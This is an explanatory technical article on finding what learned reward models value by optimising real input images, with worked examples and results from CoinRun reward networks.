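# Finding what a learned reward model values by optimising dataset examples

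## What is a learned reward model, and why ask which parts of an image it values?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. At each moment the agent also receives an observation, which in a video game is usually a small colour image. A transition consists of an observation, the agent's action and the observation that follows.

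A reward model is a neural network trained to predict how good an observation, a transition or a written answer is. It outputs a single number, the predicted reward. A reward model "values" a coin or a wall if the coin or wall raises the predicted reward. One way to find out what a reward model values is to change the pixels of a real image in small steps so that the predicted reward rises, and see which objects or regions change.

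Game designers can usually write the reward as a few lines of code, but this is harder for some other tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple approximation could score well without satisfying anyone. They therefore learned the reward from people's judgements. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, notes that developers later used the same method to train language models such as ChatGPT.

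### Where the numbers come from

If the true reward is known, training is ordinary regression. Researchers record an agent's play, note the reward that the game paid for each transition, and adjust the network to reduce its mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat r(x_i) - r_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a recorded transition, $r_i$ is the reward received for it, and $\hat r(x_i)$ is the predicted reward. The same formula applies to human ratings, with a person's score in place of $r_i$.

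Training a reward model on a game's known reward lets the researcher check any prediction against the game's own rule. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained their networks this way, and so did Filan. Michaud and colleagues add that one would expect regression on true rewards to give a more faithful model than learning from human data, which is noisy and often biased. This makes the errors they found more striking.

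Without a known reward, the usual data are comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or decline to compare. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

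$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo rating system used in chess. A clip that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, as measured by the cross-entropy loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from preferences, still starts from the same formula and loss.

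Predicted reward means different things under the two kinds of training. If a network learns by regression from a game that gives a reward of 10 for success, a prediction of 10 means success and a prediction of 700 makes no sense. A network trained on comparisons between clips of equal length learns only differences in reward. Adding 50 to the predicted reward of every step would not change the predicted probability that one clip is preferred to another, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. A large prediction from such a model is meaningful only when compared with its predictions for other inputs.

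### CoinRun, and what the network receives

Most of the evidence on optimising real examples comes from one game, CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they did not see in training. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a program generates each level from a numerical seed. The agent controls a small character, the agent sprite, which starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a revised version in Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, and Filan used that version. Levels in that version contain platforms, crates, stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms that kill the sprite.

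In CoinRun, a transition in which the sprite reaches the coin earns a reward of 10, and every other transition earns 0, including one in which the sprite dies. The game ends when the sprite reaches the coin or dies, so an agent that dies loses its chance to earn the 10 but receives no penalty. A perfect reward model for CoinRun therefore only needs to detect whether the sprite reaches the coin in a given transition. The enemies, the background and the wall at the end of the level should not affect its output.

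Each observation is an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The view is centred on the sprite, and the coin is often off the screen. The original game showed the sprite's speed as two small squares in a corner of the image. The Procgen version does not, so a single frame does not directly show how the sprite is moving.

Filan's networks took in two such images, the observation and the next observation. They did not receive the action as input, but predicted a separate reward for each of the game's 15 possible actions, and training corrected only the output for the action the agent had chosen. The reward models that Michaud and colleagues trained on Atari games received only the state after the action, as a stack of the four latest frames in greyscale. These design choices limit what a model can depend on.

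Reward is easily confused with value in the technical sense. A value function predicts the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$V(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, and was 0.999 for the agents trained in both CoinRun papers. Suppose a sprite is certain to touch the coin 100 steps from now. Its reward now is 0, but its value is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9. An enemy in the sprite's path lowers the value, because the sprite may die, but the present reward is still 0. So a value function is working correctly if erasing an enemy from the image raises its output, but the same response from a CoinRun reward model would be a mistake.

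### A good fit with the wrong cue

A network can predict rewards accurately and still depend on something unrelated to why the reward was given. The standard illustration, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a network that learns to drive by copying a human. One version is trained on images of the road and dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the human's driving well, but only the masked version drives well on the road, because the dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the unmasked version has learned to brake only when the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the correlation to a common cause, the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light.

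Michaud and colleagues applied the example to reward models. A reward model that learns from the same driver may assign positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. Its rewards would match the driver's behaviour throughout the recorded data, but an agent trained on them would probably be unsafe.

The usual safeguard is to test the network on data held back from training. That fails here because the held-back data come from the same drives, where the light also comes on with the brakes. A model that relies on the light therefore makes the same predictions as one that relies on the hazard, and gets the same test loss. The test loss is the average error over situations like those already recorded, so it doesn't measure the error in situations where one cue appears without the other.

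De Haan and colleagues found that a network with lower error on held-out demonstrations can perform worse at the task. They printed the agent's previous action as a small number on the screen of the Atari game Pong. The network given this number had a lower held-out error than the network without it, but played worse. They also reproduce results from a driving simulator, where Wang and colleagues gave one of two networks the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

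These results are about policies, the networks that choose actions, but reward models have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined the causes, including distractor features that correlate with the reward without causing it. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), that study found the confusion in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons and with every method it tried for collecting preferences.

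On ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent as reward functions. *CoinRun* (2023) discusses this ambiguity. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained on ordinary levels ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek it wherever it lay. A reward model trained on ordinary levels faces a similar ambiguity, because the end wall is near whenever the sprite touches the coin, and the network could base its score on the wall instead. Even with a low test loss, a network can fail on unusual images. One of Filan's networks had a test loss of 0.046, against 0.92 for always guessing the average reward, and still gave badly wrong predictions on such images.

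Michaud and colleagues give two reasons to examine a reward model directly instead of only watching an agent trained on it. First, when an agent behaves badly, its behaviour often doesn't show whether the reward model was wrong or the agent failed to learn from a good one. Second, goals may be simpler than the means of reaching them. For example, a passenger who can't predict a taxi's turns may still know it is going to the airport. The second reason is a conjecture, and a network trained on a simple goal need not compute it in a simple way. The first reason holds even if the conjecture is wrong, and researchers can inspect a reward model before training any agent on it.

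De Haan and colleagues observe that we could find out whether the brake light matters to the expert by switching it on or off by hand and watching what the expert does. This test is far easier to run on a reward model than on a driver, because anyone with access to the network can change the light in the image, leave the road as it was, and read the new predicted reward.

### Attribution, visualisation and unusual inputs

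Repainting by hand requires a guess about what to repaint. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on interpreting image networks, distinguishes two families of methods that help to find candidates. Feature attribution assigns the network's output for a particular input to parts of that input. For a CoinRun transition with a predicted reward of 10, it might attribute most of the 10 to the pixels around the coin. Feature visualisation makes or finds inputs that strongly drive the network's output, or one of its internal units, which gives an idea of what the network responds to in general. In its best-known form, the search starts from random noise rather than a real image.

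Optimising a real example combines attribution and visualisation. Like attribution, it starts from a particular transition, so the objects already in the frame show where the changes gather, whether at the sprite, the coin or the wall. It also searches for a higher output, as visualisation does, and so produces a new image rather than marks on the old one. The game may never be able to produce that new image, and we need two terms to describe what can go wrong.

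An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the network's training data. A CoinRun frame with the coin halfway along the level is a mild case, and a frame of randomly coloured pixels is an extreme one.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has created or altered to make a network give a wrong output. For example, someone might change a few pixels in a CoinRun transition with no coin so that the reward model predicts a reward of 10.

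Because the method searches for higher output, it risks producing adversarial examples unintentionally. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising an image without constraints usually produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly.

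## How does raising a real observation's predicted reward show what the model values?

A neural network computes its output from the pixel values through a chain of simple operations, nearly all of which have a derivative. A computer can therefore work out, for every pixel in an image, how much the predicted reward would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculation, known as backpropagation, to change the network's weights. Optimising an example keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead.

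### The procedure

Write $R(x)$ for the predicted reward of an input $x$. Its gradient, $\nabla R(x)$, is a list with one number for each colour value in the input. A CoinRun transition contains two images, so the list has 24,576 numbers. A large positive number means that a small increase in that colour value would raise the predicted reward a lot, and a negative number means that an increase would lower it. The steps are:

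1. Choose a real transition as the starting example, $x_0$, and note its predicted reward. If the model has several outputs, choose one to raise. The pictures in Filan's chapter raise the prediction for action 0, which is pressing the down and left keys together.
2. Compute the gradient of the predicted reward at the current image.
3. Multiply the gradient by a small number $\eta$, the step size, and add the result to the image.
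4. Clip the image: if a colour value has gone above the valid maximum or below the minimum, set it back to that limit.
5. Return to step 2, and continue for a fixed number of rounds or until the predicted reward reaches a chosen level.
6. Subtract $x_0$ from the final image to get the difference image, and look at where the changes are largest.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the update rule

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla R(x)$$

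This is gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same rule for raising the activity of any unit in a network, and the user has to choose the step size and the maximum number of updates.

The rule works because, for a small change $d$, the predicted reward changes by approximately the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change:

$$R(x+d) \approx R(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\,d_i$$

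A small change to the observation in proportion to the gradient raises the predicted reward more than any other change of the same size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). The first step therefore changes each pixel in proportion to its influence on the predicted reward and leaves pixels with no influence unchanged.

On ordinary CoinRun levels, collecting the real transitions with the highest predicted reward couldn't separate the coin's influence from the end wall's, although it would be simpler than optimisation. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation can separate the causes of a network's response from things that merely accompany them. If the wall has no influence on the predicted reward, its pixels have a gradient of zero.

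Clipping keeps the picture printable. It also limits how far the search can raise the score just by increasing the contrast, which could otherwise happen in a network without normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signals passing through). Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) point out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that doubling all the pixel values roughly doubles the activity inside such a network. They also found that a hard limit alone left many pixels stuck at the extremes, so they added a mild penalty on large values.

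There are other ways to display the result. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, add up the gradient each pixel receives over the run and use the total to set the pixel's opacity, so areas with little gradient fade out. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) explains a visual feature by placing a real image beside two reconstructions, one with the feature's activation lowered and one with it raised. For a reward model, subtracting the gradient instead of adding it gives the lowered version. If the coin brightens in one picture and disappears in the other, the pair is better evidence of what the model values than either picture alone.

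### A worked example with three regions

Imagine a reward model that depends on only three numbers, each between 0 and 1: the brightness of the coin, $c$, of the sprite, $s$, and of the background, $g$. Its predicted reward is

$$R = 10\,\sigma(z), \qquad z = 2c + 0.5s + 0.1g - 1.3$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The coin has 4 times the weight of the sprite and 20 times the weight of the background.

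All three regions start at 0.5, so $z = 0$ and $R = 5$. The slope of $10\,\sigma(z)$ there is 2.5, and multiplying it by the three weights gives a gradient of (5, 1.25, 0.25). A step of size 0.1 raises the coin to 1.0, the sprite to 0.625 and the background to 0.525, which gives $z = 1.065$ and $R \approx 7.44$. The difference image is (0.5, 0.125, 0.025), which is proportional to the weights.

If the run continues, these proportions disappear. The coin is already at its maximum brightness, but the sprite and the background still have positive gradients and keep getting brighter. Eventually all three regions reach 1.0, with $R \approx 7.86$, and the difference image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Someone who saw only this final image would conclude that the model values all three regions equally.

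A distance penalty prevents this. Instead of maximising $R(x)$ alone, the search maximises $R(x) - \lambda\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much each departure from the starting example costs. The update becomes

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\bigl(\nabla R(x) - 2\lambda(x - x_0)\bigr)$$

The search settles where the two terms cancel, at $x - x_0 = \nabla R(x)/2\lambda$. The final difference image is therefore proportional to the gradient at the end point, however long the run lasts, as long as no pixel has hit a colour limit. With $\lambda = 5$, the three regions end up changed by about 0.41, 0.10 and 0.02, with $R \approx 7.07$.

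| How the example was optimised | Coin | Sprite | Background | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| One plain step, $\eta = 0.1$ | +0.50 | +0.125 | +0.025 | 7.44 |
| Plain steps until nothing can rise | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 7.86 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 5$, until it settles | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 7.07 |
| One Adam step, learning rate 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 5.32 |

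The last row matters because Filan used Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, instead of the plain rule, with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam divides each pixel's step by a running measure of the size of that pixel's recent gradients. On the first step this cancels the size of the gradient and leaves only its sign, so the coin and the background move by the same amount. On later steps, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less than one whose gradient keeps the same sign. A large change under Adam therefore suggests that the pixel's gradient consistently had the same sign, though the gradient may have been small.

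### Which score to start from

In the example, the first step raised the score a lot because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. If something else in the frame had added 4.6 to $z$, the three regions would look the same, but the predicted reward would start at 9.9 and the slope would be about 0.1 instead of 2.5. The gradient would be roughly 25 times smaller, about (0.2, 0.05, 0.01), so the same step of 0.1 would brighten the coin by only 0.02. The slope is equally small near the bottom of the sigmoid, at $R = 0.1$. Starting from a middling score gives the prediction room to rise and makes it most responsive to changes in the observation.

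A middling score also often means that some of the content the model values is already in the frame. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which develops a version of this method for image classifiers, shows why that helps. In its example, optimising a photograph of an iguana to raise the classifier's output for "school bus" changes the picture a great deal, although the classifier had detected nothing like a bus in the original. An image that already fits the target perfectly doesn't change at all, because no small change can raise the output further.

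In the three-region example, the gradient shrinks near the ends but its proportions stay at 20 to 5 to 1, because $z$ is a plain weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradient's direction can change too. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. A unit at zero passes no gradient back to the pixels, so two starting examples with different active units can give different pictures of what the same model values. In an extreme case, the search can fail completely. After Filan retrained one network to resist this kind of search, optimisation from scratch produced images with a predicted reward of about zero. He thinks all the units in the last hidden layer were probably at zero, which would leave the search with no gradient to follow.

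If the problem comes only from a sigmoid at the output, maximising $z$ instead of $R$ fixes it. In the example, the gradient of $z$ is (2, 0.5, 0.1) at every starting score. *Feature Visualization* recommends something similar for classifiers that end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, because raising the raw score gave clearer images than raising the probability. One suggested reason is that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the others less likely. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the equivalent is to raise the reward itself instead of the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another.

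Filan's networks have no sigmoid at the output. They average the last layer's activity over the image and take a weighted sum, so the predicted reward has no upper limit and can exceed 1,000. This let him start from transitions with a predicted reward of about 10 and still find a usable gradient. Those transitions surely contained whatever the network had learned to reward. But 10 is the maximum reward in CoinRun, so every step after the start raised the prediction above any reward in the training data. Starting from transitions with predictions near 5 would have avoided this, but CoinRun's only rewards are 0 and 10, so a prediction of 5 is already an error. A fairly accurate network makes few such predictions, and they may not be typical of how it works. Researchers have a better choice of starting examples when they use games or human ratings with a wider range of rewards.

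### Earlier searches that began with a real image

The idea became widely known through DeepDream, described in the Google research blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). DeepDream repeatedly changes a photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of an image classifier detects in it. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first pass makes it look more like one, which strengthens the detection on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

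*Feature Visualization* gives the DeepDream objective as the squared activity of the layer. If unit $i$ has activity $a_i$, the gradient of $a_i^2$ is $2a_i\nabla a_i$, so the units that are already most active contribute most to the next step, which explains the feedback. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting photograph. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. With a reward model, the result depends less on the starting example because the search raises one output with a known meaning, but the example still determines which objects can be strengthened.

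Optimisation can also expose a wrong cue. In the same blog post, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and generated images that raised the classifier's output for "dumbbell". The images contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Similarly, if a reward model's training images always showed the coin next to a wall, optimising an image to raise its predicted reward could produce a wall along with the coin.

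Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed a related method called caricaturization. It records which units the original image activates, then changes the image to raise the activity of those units, weighted by how active they were at the start. The weights stay fixed, unlike in DeepDream, so a unit that becomes active by accident during the search doesn't gain influence. They trace the first version of the idea to 2013 work by Simonyan and colleagues, who raised the output for one object class but used the gradient to make saliency maps instead of a new image. The gradient at the starting example is the simplest kind of saliency map, and optimising the example repeats that calculation as the image changes.

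In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used training images as starting points to find the different kinds of picture that a single output responds to. The "grocery store" output of their classifier, for example, responded both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. Earlier researchers had found that searches from different random images usually ended at the same result, which hid this variety. Nguyen and his co-authors sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into 10 groups, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and started one search from each average. They got distinct pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and of cinemas seen from inside and outside.

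Nguyen and colleagues also started searches from single real images, which is closer to the method for reward models, with mixed results. A search that began with an ostrich on a grassy plain kept the plain and the general style, but redrew the bird and produced more than one. Searches from pictures of stuffed or cut-open peppers turned them into whole peppers. They offer three possible reasons: the starting image may have constrained the search too weakly, the network may never have learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most searches end with them. When they started from a picture of a fish on grass and raised the "fishing reel" output, the search added more fish and no reels. Fish often appear beside reels in the training photographs, so the network may well treat fish as evidence of a reel.

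For a reward model, a difference image is useful only if most of the picture stays the same. A search that redraws the main subject, as happened with the ostriches, leaves differences all over the frame. Nguyen and colleagues also observe that a single step both intensifies existing objects and draws fragments of new ones, and that the gradient doesn't separate the two. To reduce the fragments, they updated the centre of the image more than the edges. This would be a poor choice for CoinRun, because the sprite always sits in the centre and the extra updates would by themselves produce larger changes around it.

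By 2017 the usual practice had moved back to random starts. *Feature Visualization* describes starting from dataset images as having had limited success in producing variety, and instead adds a term to the objective that pushes several images apart from each other. But explaining the score of a particular transition is a different aim from getting varied pictures of a unit, and it requires starting from that transition.

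### Staying close to the start: feature accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* again started from real images, with that second aim. It reports that earlier attempts with ordinary classifiers had failed. Either the changes were unconstrained and strange objects appeared across the whole picture, as in DeepDream, or the change in pixel values was tightly limited and the classifier's output rose while the picture looked the same to a human, as in a typical adversarial attack.

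The remedy was to measure the distance from the starting image inside the network. Let $h(x)$ be the activity of a chosen hidden layer, and let $\tau$ be a random crop of the image with some noise added. Written for a reward model, the search maximises

$$R(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\rVert$$

The method applies the same crop and noise to the current image and the original, and averages over 16 random versions at every step. The penalty is low when the network processes the two images similarly, even if individual pixels differ a lot.

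The penalty's effect depends on the layer where it is measured. With a penalty on the pixels, the search produced faint patterns spread over the whole image. A penalty on an early hidden layer concentrated the changes on the parts of the image that drove the output, and a penalty on a late layer allowed distortions. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement in preliminary trials of a similar penalty, since they suggested measuring it in one of the last layers. This also limits what we can learn from the three-region example, where a penalty on pixel values kept the proportions exactly right only because the model had three inputs and no hidden layers. With thousands of pixels, many tiny changes can add up to a large rise in the output while barely increasing the distance from the original image.

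*Feature Accentuation* tested whether a network processes its accentuated images as it does natural ones. For each pair of images, it correlated the activity in every layer and averaged the results. Images made by conventional feature visualisation correlated weakly with natural images of the same class. The accentuated images correlated with natural images more strongly, on average, than natural images did with each other. This advantage disappeared when $\lambda$ was zero, and a very large $\lambda$ improved the match in early layers but worsened it in later ones. One could apply the same test to a reward model by checking whether an optimised CoinRun transition produces hidden activity similar to that of real transitions in which the sprite reaches the coin.

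An experiment with people gave weaker support. Participants saw an explanation of why an image activated a feature in the network, then chose which of two similar images would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation (guessing gives 50%), 55.9% with natural images that strongly activate the feature, and 58.4% with accentuated images. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but the lead over natural images is only 2.5 percentage points, and the stated standard error of each average is about 5 points. Natural-looking pictures evidently gave people only a little help in predicting what the network would do.

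Because of the school-bus problem, an additional stage uses a separate attribution method to estimate which regions of the original image contributed to the output, and the final picture shows the changes only in those regions. Scaling the attribution values against a large set of natural images allows an image with no relevant content to show no changes. But the picture now depends on two methods, and a mistake in the attribution can hide a real effect.

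The penalty can make it harder to find errors in a reward model. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that exposing a wrong cue may require images that differ greatly from the original, which the penalty discourages. So it makes sense to run the search at several values of $\lambda$ and compare the results.

### Blurring, jitter, frequencies and early stopping

A distance penalty is one of several regularisers. Most of the others come from searches that start from noise, and they are still used. *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualises features inside image networks using a penalty on large pixel values, a smoothness penalty, and random shifts, scalings and rotations. These regularisers sometimes have different effects when the search starts from a real example.

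Blurring the image slightly after each step removes fine patterns before they can build up, but it also removes real edges. The usual alternative is a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In its basic form, one sharp jump in brightness adds no more to the penalty than a gradual rise of the same height, so clean edges survive while speckle, which goes up and down many times, is penalised heavily. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this basic form left isolated spikes in the image. Penalising large jumps more heavily removed the spikes but made the picture blurrier. In a CoinRun frame the coin is only a few pixels across, so much of what identifies it is fine detail that either method might damage. Blurring a real starting example also creates differences that have nothing to do with reward, so the researcher should subtract an equally blurred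 copy of the original from the result.

Jitter means shifting the image by a random amount before each step. The search then raises the average prediction over many positions:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[R(\text{shift}(x,\tau))\bigr]$$

A pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the network's internal grid gains little on average across shifts of the image, while a pattern that works anywhere keeps growing. Many image networks have such a grid because they skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, and *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the high-frequency noise to these operations. Its recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales and rotates it slightly, then shifts it again by up to 8.

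Filan also shifted his images by up to 8 pixels in each direction, hoping to avoid an "overfit" result. These shifts have little effect in his networks, which don't skip or merge positions between layers and which average the last layer over the whole image. Shifting an image therefore shifts the internal activity by the same amount and leaves the average almost unchanged, except for effects at the borders. The gradient shifts with the image too, so a fine pattern that raises the prediction in one position raises it in nearly every other. Small rotations or changes of scale would have been a stricter test.

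A frequency-based parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth to fine and rapid, and changes the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Write the image as $x = Az$, where $z$ lists the wave strengths and $A$ turns them into pixels. A gradient step on $z$ then changes the image by

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,AA^{\top}\nabla R(x)$$

If $A$ gives the broad waves more weight, as they have in natural images, then $AA^{\top}$ smooths the gradient. This doesn't change which image has the highest predicted reward, but the search takes a different path and may stop at a different local peak. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards them for long enough. *Feature Accentuation* recommends this parameterisation for most purposes. Filan used it when he optimised from scratch, but changed the pixels directly when he started from real transitions.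 His two sets of pictures therefore differ in both starting point and parameterisation, and either could explain a contrast between them.

Early stopping limits the number of steps. It matters more when the search starts from a real observation than from random noise, which contains nothing to preserve. *Feature Visualization* ran its searches for 2,560 steps. With a real start, the first few steps follow the gradient near the original transition, but each further step follows a gradient computed on an image that looks less like the game. In the three-region example, the first step gave the correct proportions, which were no longer visible by the end of the run. Filan's learning rate of 0.05 would take a pixel with a steady gradient from black to full brightness in about 20 steps if colour values run from 0 to 1, so his runs of up to 128 steps were long enough to replace the original picture.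 He presented the images after 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps, so a reader can see where the changes began before they spread.

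## What did optimised examples show about reward networks for CoinRun?

In chapter 5 of his dissertation, Filan optimised inputs to a network he had trained to predict CoinRun rewards. He started some searches from random images, some from real transitions that already had a high predicted reward, and others from transitions in which he had moved the sprite and the coin to another part of the frame. Whenever the frame contained a sprite and a coin, the first changes appeared around them. If the search ran long enough, random-looking pixels replaced the whole picture and the predicted reward passed 1,000, although CoinRun never gives a reward above 10.

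### The networks and their training

Each network has five hidden convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The layers contain 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, the same numbers as in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Filan made the networks larger than the task required so that they would be more likely to represent the quantities that matter for reward.

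Every filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so after five layers each position depends on a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels. The network then averages the last layer over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions and takes a weighted sum. If the two frames enter stacked on top of each other, as is usual, the predicted reward has the form

$$R = b + \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{p} s(p)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $s(p)$ is a local score that depends only on the patch around position $p$ in the two frames. The network can add the score of a coin on one side of the frame to the score of a wall on the other side, but it can't respond specially to the combination.

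The training data came from an agent that had already learned to play. It reached the coin in 93.6% of 9,925 recorded episodes, which contained about a million transitions. Each success produces one rewarded transition, so only 0.93% of the transitions were rewarded. Filan trained on 900,173 transitions and kept 100,019 for testing. One network trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) and reached a test loss of 0.046. Another trained for 40 epochs and reached 0.038. The loss fell by very different amounts in runs with the same settings, and he needed several runs to get these two networks.

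These losses are low. Predicting 0 for a transition with a reward of 10 gives a squared error of 100, so a network would have a loss of 0.046 if it made this error on 46 of the roughly 930 rewarded transitions in the test set and predicted every other reward perfectly.

Filan trained a network of the same design on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent explores a maze and collects coloured keys, which open locks of the same colour, until it can reach a diamond. The only reward is 10 for reaching the diamond, which ends the game. The agent that supplied the data succeeded in only 20.3% of 3,007 episodes, so about 610 of 2,622,147 transitions had a reward. Filan discarded about 95% of the unrewarded transitions, which raised the share of rewarded ones to 0.46% and left 118,598 transitions for training and 13,177 for testing. After 1,119 epochs the test loss was 0.012, compared with 0.4 for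 always guessing the average reward, though about 165 epochs would have been enough.

Filan shows optimised images only for CoinRun, and describes in detail only those from the 15-epoch network, so the Heist network is less relevant here. He reports that his other networks gave similar results when he optimised their inputs.

### Images optimised from scratch

For these searches, Filan built two frames out of waves of random strength and ran 512 steps of Adam. He repeated the search for each of the network's 15 outputs. The resulting transitions had predicted rewards between 200 and 1,200, with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 240. The one he discusses in the chapter scored 724.

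None of the images resembles CoinRun. In the example that scored 724, high-contrast shapes stand out as if in focus, at the same location in both frames. The colours there change from yellow and pink in the observation to cyan in the next observation. The images for the other actions, shown in an appendix, tend to look similar. Their similarity is weaker confirmation than 15 separate results would be, because the 15 outputs share every hidden layer and differ only in their final weights. They also had to learn the same rule, whichever keys the agent pressed.

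The change from yellow and pink to cyan is mainly a loss of red, because on a screen yellow is red plus green, magenta is red plus blue, and cyan is green plus blue. A similar loss might occur in the real game when a yellow coin disappears or the sprite covers it, but Filan did not test this explanation. The vividness of the colours probably means little. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article on a network trained to play CoinRun, also found that optimised images tended towards the most extreme colours, which include yellow, magenta and cyan.

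Filan tested two simple explanations for the high scores. The first was that the network just detects pink turning to cyan, but a plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan frame did not get a high predicted reward. The second was that only the overall mix of pixel values matters. When he shuffled the pixels of the optimised images, which keeps every colour value but destroys the shapes, the predictions fell from hundreds to between 2 and 18.

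The arrangement of the pixels therefore accounts for nearly all of the excess. But many shuffled images, which contained neither a sprite nor a coin, still scored about as high as a real transition in which the sprite reaches the coin. Filan doesn't specify whether he shuffled both frames the same way. If he shuffled them separately, he also broke the match between them, which could have contributed to the fall in score along with the loss of shapes.

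The search from noise was even less informative in *Understanding RL Vision*. The network in that study chose the agent's actions and estimated the value of the current frame, and the search raised the activity of individual hidden units instead of a predicted reward. Beyond the first layer, the results were featureless clouds of colour. The pictures did not noticeably improve when the researchers changed the amount of jitter, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, or retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites.

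They had much more success with unaltered frames. They recorded a few thousand observations, grouped the activity of a hidden layer into 16 directions, and displayed the patches of real frames that activated each direction most. For many directions, the patches showed a recognisable subject, such as a coin, a buzzsaw or the left end of a platform. So a network can respond consistently to coins in real frames even when a search from noise never produces an image of one. This is a good reason to start the search from a real frame, although the search may still make the frame unrecognisable.

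### A real transition, step by step

Filan printed one series of images from a real transition and one from an edited transition:

| Steps | Real transition: predicted reward | Edited transition: predicted reward | What the frames look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 | 9.8 | An ordinary CoinRun scene, or the same kind of scene with the sprite and coin moved |
| 8 | 50 | 25 | The area around the sprite and coin is fuzzy |
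| 16 | 96 | 46 | The fuzzy area is larger |
| 32 | 158 | 125 | It is larger again and no longer round |
| 64 | 229 | 130 | It is more brightly coloured |
| 128 | 1,401 | 1,217 | Random-looking pixels fill nearly all of both frames |

In the real transition, the changes began around the sprite and the coin, as one would hope for a network that scores contact between them. The use of Adam makes this result more informative. Adam could have changed even a background pixel with a tiny but steady gradient by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 8 steps, which would be easy to see. Filan describes no such change outside the fuzzy area, so the background pixels probably had a gradient of zero, or one that kept changing sign.

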